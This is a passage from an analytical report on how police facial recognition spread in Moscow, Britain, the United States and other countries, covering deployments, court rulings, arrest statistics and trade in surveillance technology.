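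Thirty thousand arrests in one year would be about 80 a day, against 9 a day if the total goes back to 2017. City officials said the metro system detected 221 wanted people in July 2021, or 7 a day, which fits the longer period better. The yearly figure is still possible, because the system has since spread to many more places.

None of these totals came with the number of faces scanned or false alerts, so they can't show how accurate the system is. The one outside check dates from 2020, when Anna Kuznetsova, an activist with the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, bought leaked records of her own movements over a month, taken from 79 cameras. According to Human Rights Watch, the records were right in 71% of cases. This result covers only one person's face, but it suggests that a search of the archive returned many strangers.

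Some errors led to detentions. In October 2020 the metro system matched Sergey Mezhuyev to a wanted man, and police searched and fingerprinted him. He said the picture on file was a rough composite sketch.

### Quarantine, protests and the metro gates

Moscow started using the network almost immediately. By March 2020, the city was using it to check that people under coronavirus quarantine stayed in their homes or hotels, The Moscow Times reported.

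Its use against protesters is better documented. Police take an image of a demonstrator from a city camera, an officer's video or a social media channel and compare it with official photographs, mostly from passports, including expired ones. The case file may contain the two pictures side by side, sometimes with a similarity score. One student activist scored 77.87% although he was wearing a medical mask, according to OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022). OVD-Info, which monitors political arrests in Russia, counted at least 454 detentions in 2021 that took place after the protest itself, including 363 after rallies for Navalny on 21 April.

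Even then the police pursued only a small minority. By official figures, about 6,000 people attended the April rally in Moscow, and the city's courts received just over 180 cases in the following week, about 3% of that number.

Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow court cases and found that cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. Not all of these arrests necessarily involved face recognition. Only a few cases mentioned an algorithm directly, according to Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence*, and OVD-Info found such mentions in six rulings from 2021. Both figures probably understate how often police used face recognition, because Russian police don't have to record that they used it. Defendants had little success challenging the evidence, and about 90% of 153 appeals failed.

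In early 2021 police also began stopping people before protests. That January, officers detained photo blogger Georgy Malets in the metro before he could reach a rally and told him a "Face-ID" camera had identified him, according to Reuters' *'Face control'* (2021).

The practice grew after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. OVD-Info counted at least 141 preventive detentions that year, most of them on three public holidays: 37 on 9 May, 43 on 12 June and 41 on 22 August. For the 2023 Reuters investigation *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, Masri interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in metro stations. All but one said they had understood from officers that face recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 said officials had mentioned Sfera.

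Cameras at the metro's ticket gates photograph each passenger, and software compares the face with a database. Police arrived within seconds or minutes. One courier, Sergei Pinchuk, said the officers who stopped him had a handheld device showing about ten pictures of him, apparently from metro cameras on different days. If so, the system was keeping a history of his journeys as well as alerting police.

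By October 2022 police were also using the metro cameras to find men avoiding military service, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022). Officers told at least two of the men they caught to go to the front.

These accounts are strong evidence of routine use because they come from different people, agree on the details and describe the same stations over months. They do not show how many critics passed the gates without an alert.

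### The Russian rulings and *Glukhin v. Russia*

Russian courts did not slow the rollout. Alena Popova, a lawyer and activist, sued the city after a court fined her over a 2018 protest, alleging that police had identified her with face recognition. A Moscow district court dismissed her case in November 2019. It largely accepted the city IT department's argument that its images were not personal data, because the department compares faces without knowing names and only the police identify people. The same reasoning would exempt almost any system in which one agency holds the images and another holds the names.

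Popova sued again, joined by the opposition politician Vladimir Milov, asking for a ban on the technology at mass events. The system went fully live before the hearing, and in March 2020 the court ruled that it did not violate residents' privacy. A month later parliament passed a law letting Moscow test artificial intelligence free of most restrictions on personal data.

The case later decided by the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg began before the big expansion. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist then facing prison for peaceful protest. Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel the next day and had his name and address by 26 August. On 30 August they arrested him at a metro station, and he said they told him that facial recognition cameras had found him. A court fined him 20,000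 roubles (about 283 euros) for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

The European Court of Human Rights first had to decide whether the police had used face recognition at all, since no document said so. The judges accepted that they had, for several reasons:

- Police had identified an unnamed man within two days and never explained how.
- Russian law did not require them to keep a record of using the software.
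- The government did not deny it when the Court asked.

In July 2023 the Court unanimously found violations of Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him 9,800 euros plus costs. The judges accepted that the police had some legal basis, but strongly doubted that the law was good enough. The law did not limit whom the police could target or for which offences, and the government pointed to no system of authorisation or supervision. The Court held that live recognition needs the highest level of justification, and that a peaceful protester's minor offence did not meet that standard. It did not decide whether police may use face recognition in general.

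The judgment came three and a half years after the full launch. By then, the Russian government had stopped answering the Court in March 2022, and Russia had ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights that September. The ruling therefore matters more for other European countries than for surveillance in Moscow.

### Beyond the capital

Russia's regions began piloting facial recognition in September 2020, in ten cities including Nizhny Novgorod. The federal government had not yet decided how to pay for the networks, according to Biometric Update's *NtechLab face biometrics piloted in ten more Russian cities' public security systems*. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted just over 5,000 recognition cameras outside Moscow. Moscow already had 20 times as many by January 2020.

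Spending rose after the invasion. According to The Moscow Times (2023), 24 of the 56 recognition systems operating in Russia in August 2023 had been registered after 2022. That October, NtechLab's chief executive said its system worked in 60 regions, up from five in 2021, the investigative site VSquare reported. Sobyanin gave the same figure for Sfera in August 2026. Russia counts 89 regions, including the Ukrainian territory it has annexed, so either claim would put the technology in about two-thirds of them.

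Some regions had only a handful of cameras with face recognition. The Moscow Times counted more than half a million recognition cameras nationwide in 2023, with 32,000 in Tatarstan and 15 in Chukotka, in the far north-east. That national total looks too high. Biometric Update's *Russia spends $1B on video surveillance purchases* put the share of cameras with face recognition at no more than 5% in 2024, and Sobyanin's 2026 figure for Moscow's own network, which reaches 63 other regions, was 150,000 cameras.

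If Moscow still has the 105,000 recognition cameras it had in 2020, at most 45,000 of the 150,000 are elsewhere, or about 700 per region, not counting systems that regions run separately. Most of the cameras Sobyanin counts in other regions therefore probably just record video, and recognition is probably concentrated at stations and airports.

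## How did deployment go in Britain and the United States?

British and American police had face recognition software about as early as Moscow did, but neither country has connected it to most of a large city's cameras. British police mostly scan crowds from vans that stay for a few hours. They scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, up from 4.7 million in 2024. American police mostly search stored photographs, and some have done so since 2001.

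In Britain, the pandemic and a court ruling stopped live facial recognition until 2022, and government money for vans later helped it spread. In the United States, official collections of licence and arrest photographs made it easy to search for faces, but local politics and scattered camera ownership kept live recognition rare. Since 2025, American immigration officers have also had face search on their phones.

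### Early British trials and the Bridges case

*The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) dates live facial recognition in Britain to 2015, when Leicestershire Police reportedly used it at the Download music festival, about 14 months after the "beats humans" headline. Most accounts date it from the 2016 Notting Hill Carnival. The Met's ten trials and South Wales Police's first deployment, at the 2017 Cardiff football final, came after Download.

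No law dealt specifically with the technology. Forces relied on their general powers to prevent and detect crime, within the limits of data protection and human rights law. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, took South Wales Police to court with support from the rights group Liberty. He said the cameras had scanned him while he was shopping in Cardiff in December 2017 and again at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. He lost in the High Court in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three grounds:

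- The force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.
- The force's data protection assessment was inadequate.
- The force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The judges also held that scanning Bridges had been proportionate, because the effect on him was slight. The police could therefore comply with the ruling by tightening their policies, without giving up the technology.

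Police forces paused live deployments for nearly two years after the judgment, according to Wilding. The ruling was probably only part of the reason, because the first coronavirus lockdown had emptied the streets five months earlier. In 2022 the College of Policing published national guidance on watchlists and locations, and the Met and South Wales Police resumed deployments.

### How quickly live use grew

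Police in Britain deployed live facial recognition vans 63 times in 2023 and at least 256 times in 2024, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars* (2025). Only eight of the UK's 48 forces were known to have used the technology by then. Statewatch's *England* (2026) lists 14 forces using it, at least four of which had started in the previous six months. The list omits Northamptonshire, which had used it earlier.

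Central government paid for much of this. After the riots of summer 2024, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised wider use of face recognition, and a year later the government gave seven forces 10 vans to share. In January 2026 the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced that the number of vans would rise from 10 to 50, with £11.6 million for live face recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026). If the money went only on the 40 new vans, each would cost about £290,000.

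In November the Home Office described a similar investment as tripling the number of vans, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Forty new vans would triple a fleet of 20, so the ministry may have started counting vans that forces had bought, or it may have scaled the plan back.

The best evidence of daily use comes from the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of every operation from 6 January to 16 October. It lists about 295 operations, more than all British forces together ran in 2024. The watchlist grew from about 16,800 people to about 18,600, roughly one for every 500 Londoners. Every operation used a match threshold of 0.64, the strict setting that missed about one in five volunteers in the 2022 test.

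This is still a small operation compared with Moscow's 105,000 cameras. The 295 deployments, at about five hours each, total about as many hours as one site running day and night for two months.

Staffing limits the growth. Wilding watched a deployment in Hammersmith in March 2026 and saw around ten uniformed officers next to the van. If that number is typical, the Met spent about ten officer-hours on the street for each arrest in 2026. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on live recognition for the Met and nationally, told the High Court that an arrest by traditional methods takes 53.9% more officer time. The Met confirmed to Wilding that the comparison left out the cost of the technology and did not account for the offences involved.

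### Arrests per face scanned

Published figures for faces scanned per arrest range from about 2,500 to almost 40,000. The highest figure almost certainly comes from a typing error, probably a dropped digit. Statewatch reports that 1.7 million scans in London in early 2026 led to 44 arrests. But in the Metropolitan Police log, the running total reached 1.7 million faces on 17 April, and by then officers had made 444 arrests.

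Among the sources for the table's other figures, Computer Weekly quotes the London Assembly member Zoë Garbett on 2024, and South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives a count for 2025 that seems to stop before the end of the year. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* covers the borough of Westminster. For Essex, Statewatch repeats a figure from The Guardian, and ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) summarises a test of 22 deployments. The Manchester row is the sum of five consecutive entries, from December 2025 and January 2026, in Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026).

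| Force and period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, 2024 | nearly 2 million | 804 | about 2,500 |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | at least 3,100 |
| Met, most of 2025 | over 3.5 million | 1,010 | about 3,500 |
| Met, Westminster only, 2025 | over 1 million | 147 | at least 6,800 |
| Met, January to 17 April 2026, press figure | 1.7 million | 44 | 38,600 |
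| Met, January to 17 April 2026, police log | 1.70 million | 444 | 3,800 |
| Met, January to 16 October 2026, police log | 4.65 million | 1,496 | 3,100 |
| Greater Manchester, five deployments | 86,000 | 14 | 6,100 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025, press figure | 2.2 million | 117 | 18,800 |
| Essex, 22 evaluated deployments | 353,000 | 57 | 6,200 |

With the error corrected, London's ratio has been fairly steady at one arrest for every 2,500 to 3,800 faces. The Essex figures differ by a factor of three and may cover different periods, so they don't give a reliable rate for that force.

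The number of faces scanned per arrest depends heavily on where the police put the cameras. In the 2026 log, deployments at North End in Croydon, a south London shopping street, produced one arrest for every 2,600 faces. At Oxford Circus, which is full of tourists and commuters, the figure was one for every 10,800. Both sites used the same software and threshold.

Critics correctly argue from the ratio that police scan thousands of innocent people for each arrest, but the ratio is little help in judging whether the arrests were worthwhile. Wilding analysed arrests from police announcements and freedom of information requests and found that theft was the most common offence, although police publicity concentrates on suspects wanted for violent and sexual crimes. The Metropolitan Police reported that over a quarter of the 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 involved violence against women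 and girls. Both findings can be true, because theft can be the most common offence without accounting for most arrests.

The log also has at least 17 confirmed false alerts, or about one for every 270,000 faces. A few rows have missing or contradictory entries, so the real number may be slightly higher.

### Fixed cameras, phones and council networks

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of Croydon's high street, which freed its vans for use elsewhere. Staff monitored the cameras remotely and switched them on only when officers were in the street to make stops. In 24 operations, the cameras scanned more than 470,000 people and led to 173 arrests and one false alert, according to the Met's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026).

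The force also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with a year earlier. Wilding had examined an earlier claim of a 12% fall in some crimes and found that crime had risen in one of the areas beside the cameras and in three of the six neighbouring wards. Without a comparison with similar streets, a fall in one place over six months can't establish that the cameras caused it.

In June 2026 the Met announced that it would install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) quoted the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, as saying that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals". The Met had first used live recognition at a protest that May, at a march organised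 by the far-right activist known as Tommy Robinson. Its log for that day lists a deployment at King's Cross that scanned about 13,000 faces and led to three arrests.

The technology is also spreading less visibly, through phones. Police in South Wales and Gwent introduced an app in 2024 that lets an officer photograph somebody and search for a match on the spot. The Met is running a trial of handheld devices, which the public learned about only after Garbett questioned London's mayor.

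Local councils may deploy face recognition at city scale before the police do. North Tyneside and Preston, both in northern England, each operate more than 100 cameras with face recognition, according to Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026). The councils use them against crime and anti-social behaviour. The software comes built into new cameras, and the council decides which functions to switch on. In London, Hammersmith and Fulham Council has approved face recognition for parts of its camera network.

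### Searching the Police National Database

British police mostly use face recognition to search stored photographs, not to scan passers-by from vans. In 2014, forces added a face search function to the Police National Database, which then held 12 million custody photographs. Alastair MacGregor, the independent commissioner who oversaw police use of DNA and fingerprints, learned of the function at a meeting five days after it went live.

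According to Wilding's figures, police ran 3,360 searches in 2014 and nearly 20,000 in 2021. The database then received a better matching algorithm, and searches rose to 85,000 in 2022. The photographs, the users and the legal position hardly changed between those two years, so the rise is unusually good evidence that poor accuracy had been limiting use. Police now run over 25,000 searches a month, equivalent to 300,000 a year, on a database of more than 19 million images.

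The database also contains photographs of people who did nothing wrong. In 2012 a judge ruled that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people they had released without charge, but forces still held most of them a decade later. In January 2026 one such photograph led police to arrest Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, for a burglary in a town he had never visited. Police have also searched passport and immigration photographs. A bill before Parliament in April 2026 would have opened the way to searches of driving licence photographs too.

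### The state of British law in December 2026

Britain still has no law specifically for police face recognition. The government consulted on one from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026 and published its plans on 4 November. It wants an independent watchdog, a legally binding code of practice and compulsory independent testing for bias. If a force breaks the rules, the watchdog could ask a court to stop it using the technology.

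The planned law would also require officers to believe that wanted people could be present in an area. This requirement may not restrict much, because with 18,000 names on the watchlist, a wanted person could be on almost any busy London street.

William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plans but asked how the law will define necessity and proportionality and whether the watchdog will have enough money. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), dated 17 November, he was still waiting for the government to lay the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. All five permanent holders of the post since 2013 have called for stronger regulation.

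Ministers and the police argue that clearer law would increase the use of face recognition. The Home Office said existing rules do not give forces the confidence to use the technology "at significantly greater scale". Mahmood calls it the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. The Metropolitan Police says about 80% of Londoners support its use.

Liberty objected that the government had announced 40 more vans while its own consultation was still open. Big Brother Watch (2025) said the cameras risk making London "feel like an open prison". In January 2026 its director, Silkie Carlo, and Shaun Thompson, whom the Met had wrongly stopped, asked the High Court to find the Met's policy unlawful. Their lawyer argued that the policy permitted the cameras in most of London's public spaces. The court ruled for the Met, so forces can expand their use of the cameras under their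 own policies until Parliament acts.

Divided purchasing has also slowed adoption. Each of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales buys its own technology, and the government blames this for patchy use. It plans a National Police Service that would buy centrally, and has set aside £26 million for a new national face recognition system. But officials abandoned another national project, an attempt to modernise the Police National Database, because it missed its targets for time, cost and quality, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026).

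### Why American police searched photographs

In 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, tried face recognition on live street cameras, which led to no arrests. The same year, the sheriff's office in neighbouring Pinellas County used federal money to build a system for searching stored photographs, which became a statewide tool as other agencies joined. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016), from Georgetown University's law school, reports that by 2016 police were running about 8,000 searches a month in the system, including searches of driving licence photographs, and that officers did not need reasonable suspicion to start one.

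Photo search suited American policing because states already had licence and arrest photographs of most adults, and investigators could tolerate a long list of wrong candidates. Small departments could also ask a larger agency to run the search, so they didn't need their own system. Garvie and colleagues estimated that one in four American police departments could run face searches by 2016 and that about half of all adults were in a database police could search.

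Live recognition would have required a connected camera network, but the United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and private owners control many of the cameras. Orlando, Florida, tested Amazon's software on live video and ended the trial in 2019, saying it could not spare the resources to make the system work. Detroit bought software that could run on live video in 2017. After a public dispute, its police oversight board banned live use in 2019 but allowed photo searches in violent crime and home invasion cases.

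The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) also built a search tool, which it began piloting with a few states in 2011. In 2014 it announced that its new identification system, including face search, was fully operational. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the bureau's specialists could search more than 641 million photographs by 2019, many of them in state licence databases and other agencies' collections. They had run over 390,000 searches since 2011, or about 50,000 a year. In those years British police ran fewer than 20,000 searches a year in their national database.

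The tool was not very accurate at first. In the FBI's own tests, it included the right person in a list of 50 candidates 86% of the time. The auditors criticised the bureau in 2016 for not testing shorter lists or checking how often the tool returned the wrong people.

New York police received 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019 and found possible matches in 2,510 of them, about one in four. The department says a match is a lead that detectives must confirm with other evidence. The wrongful arrests in Detroit happened after investigators relied too heavily on such leads.

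### Clearview AI

The New York company Clearview AI made it possible for police to search for faces without a government database. Its founders, Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz, began in 2017 to collect photographs from Facebook, YouTube and millions of other websites without asking the people in them. A police officer uploads a picture, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared, which often give a name.

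Kashmir Hill revealed Clearview AI's methods in *The New York Times* in January 2020. By then the company had three billion images, several times as many as the FBI could search. It said more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its system in the previous year. Individual officers could sign up for a free trial without going through a purchasing department, and some police chiefs did not know that their staff were using it. No other system in this history spread to so many agencies so quickly, although opening a free account takes less commitment than signing a contract.

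Hill also described why detectives liked it. The Indiana State Police used it to solve a shooting within 20 minutes from a bystander's phone video of a gunman who was in no government database. Investigators have since used it to identify victims of child abuse. Civil liberties groups object that everyone with a picture online becomes a potential suspect and that no legislature approved this.

The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under an Illinois law that requires consent before a business collects face data. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide and to stop serving Illinois police for five years, but police elsewhere could keep using it. In 2023 the company told the BBC that it had 30 billion images and that American police had run nearly a million searches.

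### Airports and borders

Live face recognition became routine in American airports. Congress had wanted a system to record visitors' departures since 1996, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began testing face recognition for it at Atlanta airport in 2016. At a departure gate, the software compares each traveller with stored photographs of the people booked on that flight. This is much easier than recognising people in the street, because the list is short and travellers stop and face the camera.

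The Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers, uses an even simpler check that compares each traveller with the photograph on their identity document. Its cameras were in more than 80 airports by 2024, and passengers may refuse the check. Foreign travellers have less choice, because a federal rule that took effect on 26 December 2025 lets CBP photograph all non-citizens when they enter or leave the country.

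### City bans and partial reversals

San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using face recognition in May 2019. Several cities followed within two years, including Oakland, Boston, Portland in Oregon, and Minneapolis. Supporters of the bans cited racial bias and the risk of mass surveillance. The campaign for bans grew after the police murder of George Floyd in May 2020, when IBM left the business and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the software to police. These withdrawals had a limited effect on police departments, since most bought from specialists such as NEC, Idemia, DataWorks Plus and Clearview.

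Some states and cities later loosened their rules.

| Place | Restriction | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| California | three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras, from 2020 | expired at the start of 2023 |
| Vermont | ban on police use, 2020 | exception in 2021 for cases of child sexual exploitation |
| New Orleans | ban on city use, 2020 | council allowed searches for violent crime suspects in 2022 |
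| Virginia | ban on local police use unless the legislature approved it, 2021 | legislature allowed it in 2022, with accuracy and reporting rules |

New Orleans reversed its facial recognition ban in large part because violent crime was rising, and police said the ban kept them from solving murders and shootings. In Virginia, better benchmark results allowed lawmakers to reverse the ban by setting a minimum accuracy score based on NIST's tests.

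Police also got around local bans and limits on face recognition. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A year later it found that New Orleans officers had been getting live alerts on their phones since 2023 from Project NOLA, a charity that runs a private network with more than 200 face recognition cameras. The city's 2022 rules allowed searches only for specified types of crime and through trained examiners. New Orleans is the clearest known case of an American police force routinely using live recognition on city streets. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025.

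Most American police departments were never banned from using face recognition. Congress had passed no general law on police use of it by the end of 2025, so the rules depended on the city or state. Bans probably slowed live recognition more than photo search, because they made it politically risky for large cities to build a visible system, while detectives could search photographs without anyone outside the department noticing.

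### Immigration officers' phones

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) extended face search from the office to the street. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that ICE officers had an app called Mobile Fortify, which compares photographs they take with government records. The app uses CBP's matching system, built for travellers, and can search about 200 million images. According to internal documents the site obtained, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government may keep the photographs, including those of American citizens, for 15 years.

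In January 2026 the state of Illinois and the city of Chicago sued the federal government, alleging that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. That would be at least 400 scans a day over the app's first eight months or so. The government needed no new cameras or database, and it had a strong reason to hurry because the Trump administration had made mass deportation a priority. Officials say the app is a lawful way to identify people. Civil liberties groups say that officers use it on people they have no reason to suspect, and that searching 200 million faces for a match to a phone picture taken in the street will sometimes identify the wrong person.

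The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees both ICE and CBP, then turned to local police. In November 2025 CBP released a similar app for police who help with immigration enforcement under federal agreements, but it disappeared from Google's app store within weeks. In June 2026 NPR reported on a newly revealed department document that describes plans to give local police face recognition technology (Anderson and Martínez, 2026, *DHS document shares plan to give local police departments facial recognition tech*). The document is evidence that the department plans to do this, but not that local police are using the technology. If the department carries out the plan, a small police department could get access to federal face search without buying anything. City bans would also face a new test, because the federal government would own both the software and the photographs.

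## How did the technology spread to other countries?

Most governments outside China and Russia bought face recognition from foreign suppliers, so even countries that did no research on it could get it. By the most widely quoted count, 78 governments had some form of it for public surveillance by 2022, but very few are known to run it across most of a city's cameras. India went further than most, with live recognition at 143 railway stations by 2025. The European Union banned most live use by police from February 2025.

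### Counting the adopters

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, found AI surveillance in 75 of 176 countries. Feldstein and volunteers searched news reports, company websites, academic articles and other public sources, mostly from 2017 to 2019. They used weak sources such as blog posts only if several other sources agreed with them. *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) raised the total to 97 of 179 countries.

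| Countries with documented systems | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 75 | 97 |
| Smart-city or safe-city platforms | 56 | 64 |
| Face recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing, such as crime prediction | 52 | 69 |
| Social media monitoring | not counted | 38 |

The two editions' totals aren't comparable because the second, from 2022, added social media monitoring. The share of countries with face recognition is a better guide, and it rose from 36% to 44% in under three years. The definition of face recognition may also have changed, since the 2022 edition excludes automatic passport gates at airports.

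Feldstein gives each country a yes or a no, so a government with one documented system counts the same as China. He chose not to score scale because the evidence was too thin. He also describes the same 97 governments as having "acquired" these tools and as "actively using" them, although buying a tool does not prove that a government uses it.

Some of the early evidence did not concern AI. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, found sources that described ordinary cameras, including two case studies from 2009, and a Canadian article about a privately run shopping mall. Feldstein corrected these entries. IPVM also thought the index understated how easily anyone could buy the technology, because the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision was selling face recognition cameras almost everywhere. Feldstein replied that he wanted to record government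 use at scale, and that a few cameras in one police department reveal little, but his yes-or-no measure cannot distinguish large deployments from small ones.

The campaign group Freedom House found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 18 of 65 countries in the year to May 2018. Feldstein's 2019 paper reported it in 47 of the same 65 a year later, but much of that increase probably came from a more thorough search.

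Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* reports that 52 of the 97 adopters were democracies. It also reports that a smart-city project in Kenya had barely started after 13 years, and that people Feldstein spoke to in the Philippines called the government's investment in Chinese surveillance technology largely "security theater".

### Who sold it to whom

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) built a different measure, based on sales between countries, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They started from the 1,300 sources behind Feldstein's first index and confirmed that 313 described an actual trade deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies named there, and of 2,878 more from a financial database. Software picked out likely deals, and a person checked each one.

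Researchers found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting countries and 136 importing countries. China made 250 of the deals and the United States 215. China sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies, and the United States sold to 57.

To test whether China is unusually strong in this trade, the economists compared it with trade in 16 other groups of advanced goods, such as those connected with robots and genomics. In simplified form, their model is

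chance of trade = β₀ + β₁ × (exporter is China) + β₂ × (product is surveillance AI) + β₃ × (both) + controls

With controls that include the size of the two economies and the distance between them, China was 47 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a given country than its other exports and the pattern among other exporters would predict (β₃). The equivalent figure for the United States, the second-largest exporter, was more than 10 points lower.

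China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after allowing for its other exports. American sales did not show this pattern. Counting all suppliers, mature democracies still bought more, averaging 18 deals each compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies, which fits Feldstein's finding that mature democracies are major users.

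The study's finding about unrest is its most striking and its least certain. When an autocracy or weak democracy had a year of unusually high unrest (one standard deviation above normal), its chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The lowest of these estimates is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the others only just are. The study found no matching rise in the years before the unrest, in purchases by mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States.

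Beraja and colleagues also report that only 1 of 21 non-democracies that bought heavily during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 that bought less. By a simple calculation, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine. The economists think the imports and the decline in democracy may both result from a government's decision to tighten control, and they do not claim that the imports caused the decline.

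These findings rest entirely on announced deals. The economists know the price of only about 5% of them, so a deal for a few cameras can count as much as one for a national network. The economists also count sales between businesses. American firms may not announce their sales to autocracies, but excluding the United States from the comparison barely changed the results.

### The safe-city package

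Many of these sales were "safe city" packages, complete systems from one main supplier. The supplier installs cameras, builds the network that carries their video and equips a control room where police watch the feeds and send out patrols. The software reads licence plates and, in many versions, recognises faces. A loan on easy terms may cover the cost. Feldstein found such loans attached to Chinese offers in Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan, which might not otherwise have been able to buy the technology.

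By 2019 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei had supplied AI surveillance technology to at least 50 countries, while NEC, the largest supplier from outside China, had supplied 14. IPVM objects that the ranking partly reflects how well Huawei publicised its projects. Price doesn't obviously explain China's lead. The median Chinese contract in the export data was worth US$22.5 million, compared with US$21.5 million for other countries, though these figures don't show what each buyer got for the money.

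The package saves a government from connecting equipment from many companies, which Chinese local police were still struggling to do in 2026. It also means that a purchase is poor evidence that a government uses face recognition, because the package includes it whether or not the buyer is ready to use it. For example, Huawei contracted to cover every significant street in Belgrade, the Serbian capital. Then, in 2021 and again in 2022, the government withdrew draft laws that would have authorised biometric surveillance, after public opposition.

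European cities also worked with Chinese suppliers. The French port of Marseille began a project with ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, in 2016, with nearly 1,000 cameras planned. In 2017 Huawei gave the northern French town of Valenciennes a showcase system.

Evidence that the packages cut crime is weak. The government of Lahore, in Pakistan's Punjab province, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and Feldstein notes that crime in Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years. But Punjab has more than 100 million people, so province-wide crime figures are a poor measure of the cameras' effect in one city.

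### India's national system

India's police began with a search for missing children. In April 2018 Delhi Police, under a court order, used software to compare photographs of about 45,000 children in care homes with a missing-persons database. The software matched nearly 3,000 of them in four days, according to Innefu, an Indian company that sells such software to police. That August Delhi Police told the High Court that the system's accuracy was 2%. A year later a government ministry said the system could not even reliably tell boys from girls. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless most of the 3,000 matches were unconfirmed.

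In mid-2019 India's National Crime Records Bureau, a federal agency, invited bids for a national facial recognition system with a budget of 3.08 billion rupees (about US$45 million). Any police station in the country would be able to search it, and officers could submit photographs taken in the street, according to Biometric Update's *India issues RFP for national biometric facial recognition system*. The tender also asked for a connection to security cameras.

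The bureau then postponed the deadline repeatedly. Biometric Update's *National biometric facial recognition system tender delayed for eighth time* gives the new date as 17 July 2020, eleven months after the first. In June 2020 the bureau cancelled the tender and issued a revised one. Panoptic, a project of the digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, compared the two in *NCRB's National Automated Facial Recognition System* and found that the new version ruled out any link to security cameras but still let police load images and video from crime scenes. The bureau had also replaced the list of databases the system would draw on with the phrase "dynamic police databases" and dropped the international technical standards.

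On 4 March 2020 a minister told parliament that the system would use police records and that only law enforcement could search it, according to Rajya Sabha's *Automated facial recognition system* (2020). A week later the home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that after that year's Delhi riots, police had identified more than 1,100 people using face recognition software that drew on voter cards and driving licences. Delhi's system was separate, but its use of those records shows how little the assurance meant in practice.

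By June 2026 the bureau was using the national system to trace criminals and missing people and to identify the dead, according to The Wire's *CISF proposes facial recognition grid linked to national security database*. The article doesn't give a launch date or the number of searches. The system was therefore in use within seven years of the tender, but no public information shows how heavily police rely on it.

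### Indian stations, protests and state police

Indian Railways moved faster than the crime bureau. In 2021 it hired NtechLab, Moscow's supplier, to deploy face recognition at 30 stations in two western states, according to Biometric Update's *NtechLab contracted by Indian Railways to deploy facial recognition at 30 stations*. In 2022 a Delhi company won an €11.5 million contract for video surveillance at hundreds of stations in the east, with face recognition by Herta Security of Barcelona. *Made in Spain* (Schmidt, Aggarwal and Carrascón, 2026) reports that 540 face recognition systems were running at 143 of the 392 planned stations by 2025.

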